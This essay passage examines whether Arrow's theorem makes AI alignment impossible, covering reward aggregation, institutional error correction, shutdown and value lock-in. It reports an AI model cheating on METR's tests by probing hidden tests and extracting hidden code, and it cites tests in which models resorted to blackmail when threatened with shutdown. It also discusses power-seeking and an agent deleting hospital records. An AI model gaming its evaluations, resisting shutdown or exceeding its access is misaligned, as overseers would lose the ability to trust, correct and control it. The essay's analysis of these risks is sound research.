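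In their example, a designer of a system that recommends content cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The designer values the four equally, and the squares of the four quantities can't add up to more than 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose it starts with high diversity and wellbeing, and always increases revenue and engagement by equal amounts:

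| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Wellbeing | System's score | Value to designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system's score rises throughout, but the value to the designer rises at first and then falls below where it began. A weak optimizer that stopped midway would have been better for the designer than a strong one.

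Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under certain conditions this eventually happens whichever items the objective leaves out and however the robot optimizes. The main conditions are that pursuing more of one thing eventually does more harm than good, and that at least one of the omitted things can get bad enough. The loss then has no limit. They also show that people can avoid this loss by updating the objective regularly, provided the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can react. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists their paper among several that discuss limiting how hard a system optimizes.

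This model has only one person, whose preferences are consistent. The damage comes from leaving something out of the objective. Combining many people's preferences is one of many ways to do that, since rankings omit how strongly people feel.

### How much can an aggregate lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study what happens when an AI optimizes a score that combines many people's preferences. They measure the loss by "distortion", the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the trained AI achieves. A distortion of 2 means that, for some population, people get only half the average utility they could have had.

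On the 0 to 10 ratings used earlier for the running example, A totals 885 and B totals 720 when the 45 percent bloc rates A at 8. Borda's method uses only the rankings and picks B, so the ratio for this population is 885/720, or about 1.23.

Gölz and colleagues assume, like the August 2026 paper, that people choose more reliably when they care more. A parameter β controls how reliable they are. If someone's utility is 1 for one output and 0 for another, that person picks the first 73 percent of the time when β is 1, and 99 percent of the time when β is 5. With unlimited data and large β, the bounds on distortion are:

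| Method | AI free to choose any output | AI must stay close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about β, at most in proportion to β² | At least exponential in β, or unlimited, depending on how pairs are sampled |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About β/2 | About β/2 |

Some loss is unavoidable. If each person makes only one comparison and β is 5, every method has a distortion of at least about 2.5, so for some population even the best method achieves only about 39 percent of the possible average.

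Institutions have this problem too, and researchers first defined distortion for voting rules. If a rule uses only rankings, its distortion grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options, even if the rule is randomized. When the AI can choose any output, the bounds in Gölz and colleagues' model don't depend on the number of outputs, so searching more options doesn't by itself make the worst case worse.

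Requiring a model to stay close to the original makes RLHF's worst case much worse relative to the best policy that the restriction allows. This is surprising because developers use the restriction partly to keep a model from optimizing its reward too far. A likely reason is that an unrestricted AI only needs to identify the best output, while a restricted one has to weigh the size of each gain in reward against the distance from the original model, so errors in the size of the scores matter as well as errors in their order. Limiting optimization may still prevent extreme outcomes, but it doesn't guarantee that the AI serves people well on average.

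These bounds assume that labelers may compare any of the outputs and that the reward model is fitted to unlimited comparisons. A powerful optimizer might find outputs unlike any the labelers saw, whose scores could be wrong for reasons unrelated to disagreement between people.

### Exploiting a scorer

There is clear evidence that AI systems exploit flaws in a score. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks in June. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted cheating:

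| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out the attempts that involved cheating | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and it warns that prompts and task wording can affect how much a model cheats.

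Exploiting a scorer is different from exploiting a majority cycle. METR knew what it wanted from each task, and the model earned credit by getting around the test instead of doing the work. There were no conflicting rankings to exploit, so a better voting rule would not have helped. The same thing could happen even if everyone had identical preferences, if a developer wrote a faulty test of whether an AI had satisfied them.

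## Do human institutions have room to correct mistakes that an AI lacks?

An optimizer with a faulty objective does less damage if people notice the fault early and can still change course. Democracies often get this chance. For example, a legislature that passes two conflicting laws can discover the problem a few years later and repeal one. Delay, divided power and the chance to reverse decisions can let an institution survive its own inconsistencies. If institutions have these protections and AI doesn't, the same conflict of values could be harmless in a parliament but disastrous in an AI.

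### How friction might protect people

The fullest version of this argument is in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, by Didier Sornette, Sandro Claudio Lera and Ke Wu. They accept that people live longer and produce more than they used to, even though humanity has, in their view, no coherent objective. They argue that this was possible because feedback was slow, economic and political affairs were partly separate, and institutions and human minds worked with a lot of friction. Incompatible goals could therefore last for decades without anyone having to reconcile them, and the damage from a bad policy often stayed in one place.

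This explanation supports part of the proves-too-much reply, because if it is right, a society can do well without a social ordering. But Sornette, Lera and Wu think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work, would remove the conditions that made this possible. It would speed up decisions and tie the economy, politics and social life more closely together. Even if AGI created no new conflicts, old ones, such as the conflict between economic growth and environmental limits, could become crises before institutions had time to adapt.

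The argument holds only if AI speeds up mistakes more than it speeds up their correction. Suppose a mistaken policy does one unit of harm a day and a committee reviews it every 30 days, so that it can do 30 units of harm before anyone stops it. If an automated system makes the same mistake 100 times as fast, it can do 3,000 units of harm between reviews, and the committee would have to meet about every seven hours to keep the total at 30. But if AI also made the reviews 100 times as frequent, the harm would be no greater than before.

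As evidence, Sornette, Lera and Wu cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading programs reacting to each other within milliseconds caused wild swings in American markets. The crash also shows how much a short pause can help. American regulators later concluded that an automatic five-second halt in one futures market had eased the selling, and prices there soon began to recover. They also cite the Soviet false alarm of 1983, when a warning system reported American missiles that didn't exist. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the report and treated it as a malfunction. A fully automatic response would have left no time for anyone to question the report.

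They concede that amplification doesn't always destabilize a system. If many rivals get the same tool and compete at a fixed task, the tool may make them more equal. They expect this to matter little in politics and business, where power often comes from finding something new to do and a few actors usually find it first. That may be right, but they don't estimate how much slack a society needs or how much of it AI would remove. AI also may not threaten every source of slack equally.

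### Removing a government

The philosopher Karl Popper thought political theory should start by asking how to get rid of bad rulers without violence, rather than who should rule (*From the archives*, The Economist, 1988). His solution was to let a majority dismiss the government, though he didn't claim that the majority would usually be right. In a 1987 article for Der Spiegel, he had divided all states into those that can change their government without bloodshed and those that can't.

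A democracy can correct mistakes without its people having a single will, as India did after Indira Gandhi's government declared a state of emergency in 1975, jailed its opponents and censored the press. Voters removed her in 1977, the next government made emergencies harder to declare, and voters brought her back in 1980.

Like Riker, Popper valued elections mainly as a way to remove rulers. His approach partly avoids Arrow's theorem, because a vote on whether to keep a government has only two options. The theorem can apply again when choosing a successor from three or more parties. Popper preferred a two-party system, though for a different reason. Under proportional representation, a party that loses votes can often stay in office by finding a small coalition partner, so voters may fail to remove anyone.

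The physicist David Deutsch applies Popper's idea more widely. In a 2021 interview on Conversations with Tyler, he said that correcting a system's errors is "much more important" than getting it right in the first place. He doesn't think voting is enough by itself. If a country introduced voting without other institutions of criticism and error correction, he would expect 51 percent of the people to dispossess the other 49 percent.

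Deutsch has also criticized Arrow's framework directly. According to the blogger tarun360's summary, he objects that social choice theory treats options and preferences as fixed, while much of politics consists of inventing options and changing people's minds. Inventing an option can help in the running example. Suppose the committee, stuck with A, B and C, writes a compromise, D, which every bloc ranks second. D then beats A by 70 to 30, B by 55 to 45 and C by 75 to 25. The cycle among A, B and C remains, but the committee can choose D without resolving it.

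Arrow's theorem applies to four options as well as to three, and a compromise like D may not exist. Still, an optimizer's ability to search many options could help people here, because it might find D long before a committee would.

The owner of an AI model can currently withdraw it, much as a majority can dismiss a government, but the people the model affects usually can't. For them the model is more like an appointed official, and Popper admitted that even democracies struggle to hold officials accountable.

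### Divided powers

Some constitutions allow mistakes to be corrected between elections. Kuypers, who writes about Popper's criterion in a newsletter, describes how in the United States Congress can check the president, the president can veto bills, and the Supreme Court can review what both do. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and less than two months later the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so, and he gave the mills back. The Court had to decide only whether the president had the authority he claimed, not what Americans as a whole wanted.

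An AI trained against one reward model has no comparable court. Its developer could use a second AI to review the first, but this helps only if the two make different mistakes. If both were trained against the same reward model, the reviewer would probably approve the outputs that the reward model overrates. Dividing power among the people responsible for an AI is more reliable, for example by having one organization build it and another decide whether to release it.

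Checks also have drawbacks. Kuypers points out that a system can avoid violence and still be slow, wasteful or badly informed, and suggests judging systems partly by how hard it is to replace a ruler or a policy.

### Losers who expect to win later

Another source of slack is losers' hope of winning later, which Nicholas Miller thought majority cycles could provide. In *Pluralism and Social Choice* (1983), he noticed that the patterns of preference pluralists thought would keep a democracy stable were essentially those that social choice theorists associated with unstable majority decisions. Grofman and Uhlaner separate several meanings of "stability" and read Miller as linking unstable choices to one of them, a general willingness to accept the rules of the game.

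The running example shows how:

| Majority result | 30% bloc (A, B, C) | 45% bloc (B, C, A) | 25% bloc (C, A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | Wins | Loses | Wins |
| B beats C | Wins | Wins | Loses |
| C beats A | Loses | Wins | Wins |

Every bloc wins two comparisons and loses one. If 60 percent of people ranked the options A, B, C and the other 40 percent ranked them C, B, A, there would be no cycle, but the minority would lose all three comparisons.

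A majority cycle rules out permanent losers, meaning people who lose every comparison. Miller (1992), in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*, gives a short proof for an odd number of voters without ties. If someone lost every comparison, the majority's ranking would be the reverse of that person's ranking. One person's ranking is transitive, so its reverse is too, and there can be no cycle.

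However, a group doesn't need a cycle to avoid permanent losers. In one of Miller's examples, three voters each have a different favorite among four options, and all rank the fourth option second. This compromise beats every other option and majority preferences form a complete ordering, yet each voter wins some comparisons and loses others. So a democracy could have this source of slack even if people's values were coherent and its majorities never cycled.

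Britain's steel industry shows how a party that loses one election can reverse the winner's policy after a later one. A Labour government nationalized the industry in 1951, and a Conservative one began selling it back two years later. Labour nationalized most of it again in 1967, and the Conservatives privatized it in 1988. The repeated changes probably made the industry harder to run.

If an AI followed one fixed summary of people's preferences, the losers would have no later election to wait for. In the running example, the standard reward model ranks B first, so the 25 percent who like B least would get it every time until the developer trained a new model. Developers often train new models, but these users have no vote on what changes.

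### Exit

People can also correct a bad arrangement by leaving it. East Germans could not vote out their government, and Popper remarked in his article for Der Spiegel that the German Democratic Republic was not a democracy despite its name. But they could deprive the government of workers by leaving, and more than two million people left before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961. When Hungary opened its border with Austria in 1989, tens of thousands more left, and East Germany's rulers lost power within months.

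A dissatisfied chatbot user can easily exit by switching to a competitor. Exit helps less if the competing models were trained on similar data and give similar answers. It doesn't help people who never chose to use an AI but are affected by its decisions, such as the neighbors of a power plant it manages. Exit therefore depends on the partial separation that Sornette, Lera and Wu expect AI to weaken. But governments have always had this problem too, since nobody can escape another country's carbon emissions by moving.

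### Dependence on people's cooperation

In March 1920 soldiers seized Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing politician, as chancellor. Civil servants refused to cooperate and workers across Germany went on strike. Kapp had troops, but he couldn't govern without these people, and he fled after four days.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this kind of dependence keeps economies, cultures and states roughly in line with what people want. They think we underestimate its importance because we have never seen it disappear. They call a system aligned to the extent that it satisfies what people want, individually or collectively, and they consider today's societies fairly well aligned. Alignment in this sense is a matter of degree and doesn't require a social ordering, so they accept much of what the proves-too-much reply claims about institutions.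 But they worry that AI will remove the dependence that keeps institutions aligned.

Wages have made up about 60 percent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent. Most people can influence what the economy produces because they have money to spend, and they have money mainly because somebody needs their work. If AI did nearly all the work more cheaply, people would lose much of this influence, and strikes would accomplish little. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens content, and those companies could use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion.

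Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In the milder one, people remain comfortable, perhaps through government payments, but gradually lose control over what the economy is for. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Competition would be enough to cause either result, even if no AI sought power and no single AI took over, because companies that kept close human oversight would lose business to companies that didn't.

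This is the strongest reason to think that AI threatens corrective slack, but it depends on AI being able to replace people almost everywhere and on societies letting it happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Governments could interrupt that progress, or tax AI profits and share out the revenue before most people lost their bargaining power. Norway has remained a democracy through decades of large oil revenues, but it was already one when it found the oil. Its government also still needs Norwegians to staff its schools and police, and we have no example of a state that could do without its people altogether.

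The argument also has little to do with conflicting values, because people could lose their influence in this way even if they all agreed about everything.

### When institutions fail to correct themselves

Human institutions have made many mistakes that nobody could reverse. Sornette, Lera and Wu themselves list colonialism, wars and a wave of extinctions caused by human activity. A later government can apologize for a massacre or protect what is left of a forest, but it can't bring back the dead or an extinct species.

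A society can also vote away its means of correction. Popper acknowledged that people have voted to establish dictatorships, and noted that most constitutions require far more than a simple majority for fundamental changes. Project Syndicate's *Democracy without Democrats* raises a related case that his definition doesn't cover, in which voters remove the rulers who believe in democracy.

The slack in human institutions also protects bad arrangements. The United States Studies Centre's *The writer who warned against rising authoritarianism* notes that democratic checks apply to good policies as well as bad ones. The US House of Representatives passed a bill against lynching in 1922, but Southern senators blocked it, and Congress didn't make lynching a federal crime until 2022.

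Sornette, Lera and Wu warn that long-run progress partly reflects survivorship bias, since we judge by the societies that survived. The historical record may therefore make institutional slack look more protective than it is, which weakens their own contrast between institutions and AI. We can cite Petrov's distrust of the missile warning on his screen in 1983 as a case where institutional friction protected us, but if he had trusted it, a nuclear war might have left nobody to record the failure.

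An AI doesn't have to be a single permanent ruler either. Several companies build competing models and replace them within months, which is faster than most countries replace a government. But having many AIs leaves room to correct mistakes only if they fail independently and people can switch one off without losing something essential. In the Flash Crash, many separate trading programs made the crash worse by reacting to each other.

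### Correcting an AI from outside

People can correct an AI's mistakes even if nobody has designed the AI to leave room for correction. Suppose an AI agent deletes a hospital's appointment records while tidying its files. The developer finds the cause a week later and withdraws the agent until it has better safeguards. If the same fault had appeared in tests before release, the developer could have held the agent back before any hospital lost records.

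These decisions count against the idea that nobody can correct an advanced AI. People stopped the training without needing the AI's values to be coherent or its objective to allow for a pause. The decisions also interrupted, at least at one company, the technological progress assumed in gradual scenarios.

But withdrawing the agent after release comes too late for the first hospital, which may also have no power to order the withdrawal. In Popper's terms, the developer acts more like a government that resigns than like one that voters dismiss, and a developer under more commercial pressure might keep the agent in use. A system is also harder to stop the more a society relies on it. Withdrawing this agent would be fairly easy, whereas switching off an AI that ran a power grid could kill people.

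### Building slack into an AI

Developers could give an AI some of the room that institutions have to correct mistakes, most simply by keeping its objective open to revision. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on regular updates gives this some support, but it holds only if the AI does not change the world faster than people can react. Sornette, Lera and Wu expect advanced AI to break that condition.

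Revision also needs a rule for deciding when to revise, and majority cycles can cause trouble here. Suppose an AI starts with policy A in the running example, and people can replace the current policy with any other that enough of them prefer:

| Support needed | What happens, starting from A |
|---|---|
| More than half | C replaces A, B replaces C, A replaces B, and so on without end |
| Two thirds | C replaces A, B replaces C, and B stays |
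| 80% | A stays, although 70% prefer C |

A policy that is too easy to revise never settles, but if revision is too hard, people are stuck with whatever came first. A two-thirds rule works well for this population, but with four options even a three-quarters rule can produce a cycle. The same tradeoff applies to amending a constitution, and nobody knows the best threshold for an AI.

A second approach is to limit what an AI may do without permission. Sornette, Lera and Wu recommend delays and several stages of approval for large or irreversible decisions, limits on how fast and how widely companies deploy AI, and barriers that keep a failure in one domain from spreading to others. They point out that such limits already exist in finance, aviation and nuclear command despite intense competition. This is good evidence that limits can survive competition, at least where everyone fears the same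 disaster. But GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests suggests that developers can't yet rely on a capable model to obey limits, so they have to enforce them from outside the model.

A developer could also leave an AI uncertain about how to combine people's preferences. In the running example, Borda's method favors B and instant runoff favors A. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Borda's method is the right rule and a 40 percent chance that instant runoff is. The right choice is worth 10, and the wrong one is worth −30 because nobody can undo it. Choosing B then has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6. If asking people always reveals the right answer but reduces the value by 1, asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the AI should ask.

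This protection disappears as the AI becomes more confident. Above 97.5 percent confidence, acting at once is worth more than asking, so the AI would go ahead even though it might be wrong. We don't know how to make sure a trained model stays uncertain about the right things. It is also unclear whom the AI should ask. If the whole population voted on which rule to use, the 55 percent who prefer A to B would have a reason to pick instant runoff, whatever they thought of it as a rule.

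Finally, an AI could accept being shut down. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains that a highly capable optimizer may not do so by default, because plans that avoid shutdown better serve the vast majority of possible objectives. For example, suppose an AI can reach any of 99 outcomes if it stays on, and shutdown is one more. If we rank the 100 outcomes at random, shutdown has only a 1 percent chance of coming first.

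Developers don't pick objectives at random, so this isn't an estimate of how real systems behave. Sornette, Lera and Wu do cite some direct evidence from tests by the AI company Anthropic, in which many leading models resorted to blackmail or other harmful strategies when a simulated scenario threatened their continued operation or gave them conflicting goals. They note that some researchers warn against reading too much into such constructed scenarios. Researchers don't yet know whether training can make a very capable AI reliably accept shutdown.

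On Conversations with Tyler, Deutsch warned against programming an AGI so that it can't think certain thoughts. He regards such an AGI as a person, and expects the restriction to make it less creative but no less dangerous, and to give it a legitimate reason to rebel. His argument depends on AGI having the moral status of a person. It applies less clearly to an off switch, which doesn't restrict what the AI thinks.

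Voters can remove a government that wants to stay in office. If a defeated prime minister refuses to leave, civil servants, soldiers and police soon take their orders from someone else. People could control an unwilling AI in the same way for as long as they operate the machines it runs on and can manage without its work.

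## Do these differences restore the impossibility argument?

Suppose both rejoinders are right, so that a powerful AI would pursue a faulty summary of people's values much more forcefully than a parliament could, and people would have much less chance to correct it. This may still not restore the impossibility argument, which is that the danger comes from conflict between people's values. We can test how much conflict contributes to the danger by varying it separately from people's ability to correct mistakes.

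### Four cases

| | An institution that people can correct | A powerful optimizer that nobody can correct |
|---|---|---|
| People's values conflict | A democracy with majority cycles. It makes some bad decisions, and later governments reverse many of them. | An AI that permanently follows one summary of everyone's preferences. Anyone it serves badly has no remedy. |
| People's values agree | A village that votes unanimously for a new well. If the water turns out to be bad, the villagers dig another. | An AI whose only goal is a low reading from the pollution sensor in the village well. It tampers with the sensor while people fall ill. |

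Everyone in the village with the sensor has the same ranking, so the group can adopt that ranking and Arrow's theorem is no obstacle. The AI is dangerous because its developer gave it a badly chosen goal and nobody can take the goal back. It would be just as dangerous if it served only one person, like the designer in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, and so had no preferences to combine.

Conflict between people's preferences makes an uncorrectable AI somewhat more dangerous. A developer who recorded each person's preferences perfectly would still have to combine them, and that step can also go wrong. But ending the conflict wouldn't make the AI safe, while letting people correct it would remove much of the danger whether or not their preferences conflict.

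Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes an extreme case in which Stalin, in the 1950s, copied his own mind, or trained an AI to imitate it closely, and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Everyone in power would have had the same values, and the regime might have lasted indefinitely. MacAskill adds that a future dictator might be able to design a population that supports him. If he designed everyone to share his ranking of every option, majority cycles would disappear and the country would have a social ordering, but few people would say that AI had served humanity well.

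### Incoherence and risk

If "humanity's values" refers to nothing, then no AI can serve humanity, however weak it is and however easily people can switch it off. The two rejoinders instead support a claim about risk, since they concern how much harm a bad summary of people's values could do and how long the harm would last. That risk comes in degrees and falls when people add safeguards.

The rejoinders are also hard to reconcile with the claim that humanity's values are incoherent. Someone who warns that an uncorrectable AI would do humanity terrible damage has judged some outcomes to be worse for humanity than others. If no outcome were worse than any other, people would have no mistakes to correct. The warning requires only a partial ordering of outcomes, but that is enough for an AI to serve people better or worse.

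People can also dispute a claim about risk without disputing Arrow's theorem. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls it "astronomically unlikely" that an AI obsessed with maximizing one quantity could gain the power to exterminate humanity. It argues that the AI would have to work out everything that could obstruct its plans, and that no computer could search so many possibilities. This seems to prove too little. Hunters wiped out the passenger pigeon without working out everything that might have stopped them, and an AI could do lasting harm well short of extermination. But if the paper is right, the danger is much smaller than many people fear, and Arrow's theorem still holds.

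### When nobody can change the rule

Arrow's theorem does matter if an AI must follow a rule that nobody can later replace:

1. Every rule for combining people's rankings gives up at least one of Arrow's conditions.
2. Several rules are acceptable, and they sometimes lead to different decisions.
3. Whoever builds an AI with lasting power has to pick one of them, and nobody can change it afterwards.

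So a partly arbitrary choice would affect everyone from then on.

The choice is only partly arbitrary, because there are good reasons to reject some rules. The conclusion also doesn't imply that the AI would fail to serve humanity. But the first step does depend on the theorem, which rules out a perfect rule that would make the choice easy.

Democracies also face the first two steps, but they can often avoid the third. New Zealand's voters replaced plurality elections with a proportional system in 1993, by about 54 percent to 46. In 2011 they voted again and kept the new system.

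Permanence also makes unrestricted domain a more reasonable condition. A single decision involves only one profile of preferences, but a rule in force for centuries would have to work for many, as people died and their descendants wanted different things.

People who can change rules can avoid some failures that a fixed rule would produce. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) point out in *Axiomatic Choice* that even when no single rule can meet a condition for every profile, each profile may have some rule that meets it. For example, majority voting and the 80 percent rule each fail on a population that the other can order. A society that could switch between them would get an ordering for both populations, while an AI bound to either rule would fail on one.

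The drawback of switching rules is that it violates IIA. Suppose the society uses the 80 percent rule for the running example, so that all three options tie, and the 45 percent bloc then changes its ranking from B, C, A to B, A, C. Majorities no longer cycle, so the society goes back to majority voting. A then rises from a tie with B to first place, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

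### How plausible is permanent control?

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in detail in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI could make such choices last. They define a feature of society as locked in at a certain time if its long-run future was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. An AI that always used Borda's method might act differently each decade as people's preferences changed, but its way of combining those preferences would be locked in.

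MacAskill summarizes their argument by imagining a single power that dominates the world and wants to preserve a constitution. It trains an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and builds every military and police robot to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes. It stores copies of the AGI in several places so that no accident can destroy them all. As the enforcing AGIs learn and change, it reloads the original to check that their goals have not changed. Consulting the AGI would in effect let this power ask the constitution's drafters what they meant, which American judges can only argue about in the case of their own Constitution.

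A regime could begin with much weaker control. MacAskill suggests that leaders who can hold power for 10 years might use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. But each stage has to be safer than the last. A regime with a 10 percent chance of falling at every stage will almost certainly fall eventually. If that chance halves each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the regime has about an 81 percent chance of never falling.

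MacAskill isn't confident that anything like this will happen, though he thinks it reasonably likely that events in our lifetimes will have effects that last this long. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, is more cautious. In *Weak point in most important century lock in*, he calls lock-in one of the weakest points in his argument and his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". At the time he could cite only some informal notes by Riedel, so the later report partly fills that gap.

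There is also a technical obstacle. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States could make credible promises about its use of AI, notes that developers already struggle to steer AI systems reliably, and expects that making a system's behavior persist through many generations of successors will be even harder. A regime could try to avoid this by keeping a snapshot of one perfectly loyal model and replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies, a possibility raised in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. But a regime that stopped improving its AI would fall behind any rival that continued, so this probably works only if the regime has no serious rivals or can easily defend itself against them.

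The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so "forever just isn't at issue". But a bad rule could do enormous harm in a thousand years. MacAskill also worries that one culture could gradually displace all the others, and he wants civilization to have enough central power to halt change for a while. Hanson's better objection is that such a power would be well placed to make its own rule permanent.

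Lock-in can also happen without a dominant AI or government. *Why do we need social singularity?* attributes much technological lock-in to sunk costs, organizational routines and the need to coordinate with others. Developers might keep a Borda-like method of fitting reward models because their software and data are built around it. This kind of lock-in is more likely than a permanent world constitution and less serious, because developers could still pay to replace the method.

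### Could an arbitrary rule still serve people?

Some arbitrary choices, such as which side of the road people drive on, do no harm even if they last for centuries. The choice between acceptable voting rules may be similarly harmless if the rules nearly always agree. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Unexpected Consensus Among Voting Methods* describes research by Michel Regenwetter and colleagues, who studied American Psychological Association elections and found strong agreement between methods that earlier work had treated as irreconcilable. Darmann, Grundner and Klamler (2019), in *Evaluative voting or classical voting rules*, also found rather high agreement in real preference data.

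This makes the choice of rule less important, but an AI with lasting power would make many decisions. If two rules disagreed on only 1 percent of them, the developer's choice of rule would determine the result of about ten in every thousand major decisions.

A rule can also become worse as circumstances change, as the US Senate shows. Every state has two senators, and the Constitution forbids taking away a state's equal vote in the Senate without its consent. In 1790 Virginia, the largest state, had about 13 times as many people as Delaware, the smallest. California now has almost 70 times as many as Wyoming. Arrow's conditions don't forbid such inequality, so nobody could have foreseen the problem from his theorem. The United States has managed with this rule partly because it has other institutions, including a House of Representatives whose seats depend on population. An AI that followed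 one rule for everything would have nothing to offset the rule's faults.

Another reply is that every acceptable rule rejects an option if everyone prefers another available option. Whichever rule the developer locked in, the AI would avoid disasters that everyone wanted to avoid. But this protection can fail if even a few people want the disaster. Suppose an AI uses plurality to choose among 199 options, one of which is catastrophic. One percent of people rank the catastrophe first. The other 99 percent rank it last, but their first choices are split evenly among the remaining 198 options, so each of those gets 0.5 percent and the catastrophe wins.

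Borda's method and instant runoff would both easily reject an option that nearly everyone ranks last. So a developer who wanted to lock in a rule should require more than respect for unanimity, and at least exclude any rule that can choose such an option. With that requirement, the reply is fairly strong. The developer's choice of rule would still be partly arbitrary, but it would mostly decide between results that many people could accept.

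### Rules for choosing rules

An AI could avoid a permanent choice if it had a rule for changing its rule. Someone would then have to choose the second rule, and perhaps a third for changing that one. Buchanan and Tullock noticed this problem in 1962, and *Individual Choice of a Political-Economic Process* (1972) remarks that it "has the flavor of an infinite regress".

The regress can be a real obstacle. Suppose the people in the running example have to choose among three voting rules and care only about which option each would produce. They then rank the rules exactly as they rank the options:

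| Rule | Option it produces | Winner if people use it to choose among the three rules |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | B | Plurality, with 45% of first places |
| Instant runoff | A | Instant runoff, by 55 to 45 over plurality |
| Pairwise votes, with this rule or its option entering last | C | Pairwise votes, by 70 to 30 over instant runoff |

Each rule selects itself. If people then vote on how to choose among the rules, the same thing happens, so they never get closer to a decision.

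This depends on people caring only about results. Abramowitz and Mattei stress that people also care how a group decides, so voters who disagree about A, B and C might still agree on which procedure is fairest. But such agreement can be unreliable. One of their examples is a researcher who thinks a conference should choose its best paper by plurality, but who would accept any rule if his own paper won.

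Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, ask the more practical question of whether a voting rule would survive a vote to replace it. They call a rule self-stable if no alternative would get enough votes under that rule to take its place. Suppose 60 people out of 100 want all decisions to need a two-thirds majority and 40 want a simple majority. If a simple majority decides everything, the 60 can vote to change the rule, so it isn't self-stable. Once they have a two-thirds rule, the 40 can't change it back.

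A constitution can also have one threshold for ordinary decisions and another for changing that threshold. Barbera and Jackson prove that some self-stable constitution of this kind always exists, but familiar ones may not be self-stable. California used to require a two-thirds vote to approve school bonds, but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000, 53.4 percent of voters lowered it to 55 percent.

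Self-stability doesn't make a rule good, and Barbera and Jackson don't claim that it does. If 20 of the 60 people in the example later changed their minds, a total of 60 would want the simple majority back and still couldn't get it. An AI's self-stable rule might likewise be merely locked in.

People can refuse to follow the highest rule of a human institution, but an AI might not allow this. The first American constitution, the Articles of Confederation, required every state to agree to any amendment. The framers of the present Constitution ignored this requirement and provided for the new document to take effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it. An AGI that enforced its own amendment rule could prevent anything similar. The regress is therefore a bigger problem for such an AI than for a democracy, even though both have to start from some rule that nobody has fully justified.

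### Where agreement is too thin

Amendment rules and respect for unanimity help only as far as people agree. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, suspect that people may agree on less than a list of shared moral principles would suggest. An AI also has to follow laws and manners, which vary widely, and people disagree about what should happen when laws or manners conflict with morality.

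Since nobody can prove which norms are right, supporters of democratic alignment hope to justify an AI's norms politically, by giving everyone affected by those norms a say. Steingrüber and Baum treat this as a problem of legitimacy, and don't conclude from disagreement that an AI has nothing to align with. But a permanent rule would make the problem harder to solve, because it would also govern people born too late to have a say in it.

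Agreement helps least when people must divide something they all want. If three groups must share 100 units of a resource and each cares only about its own share, unanimity rules out waste but permits every division of the full 100, including one that gives a single group everything. MacAskill's example is the settlement of space. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, its first owners may be able to keep it indefinitely. Governments could let whoever arrives first keep each system, which would favor the most powerful, or hold an auction, which would favor the richest. They could also look for a fairer procedure, but they might disagree about what is fair. Everyone might prefer any of these to a war and still not agree on how to choose among them.
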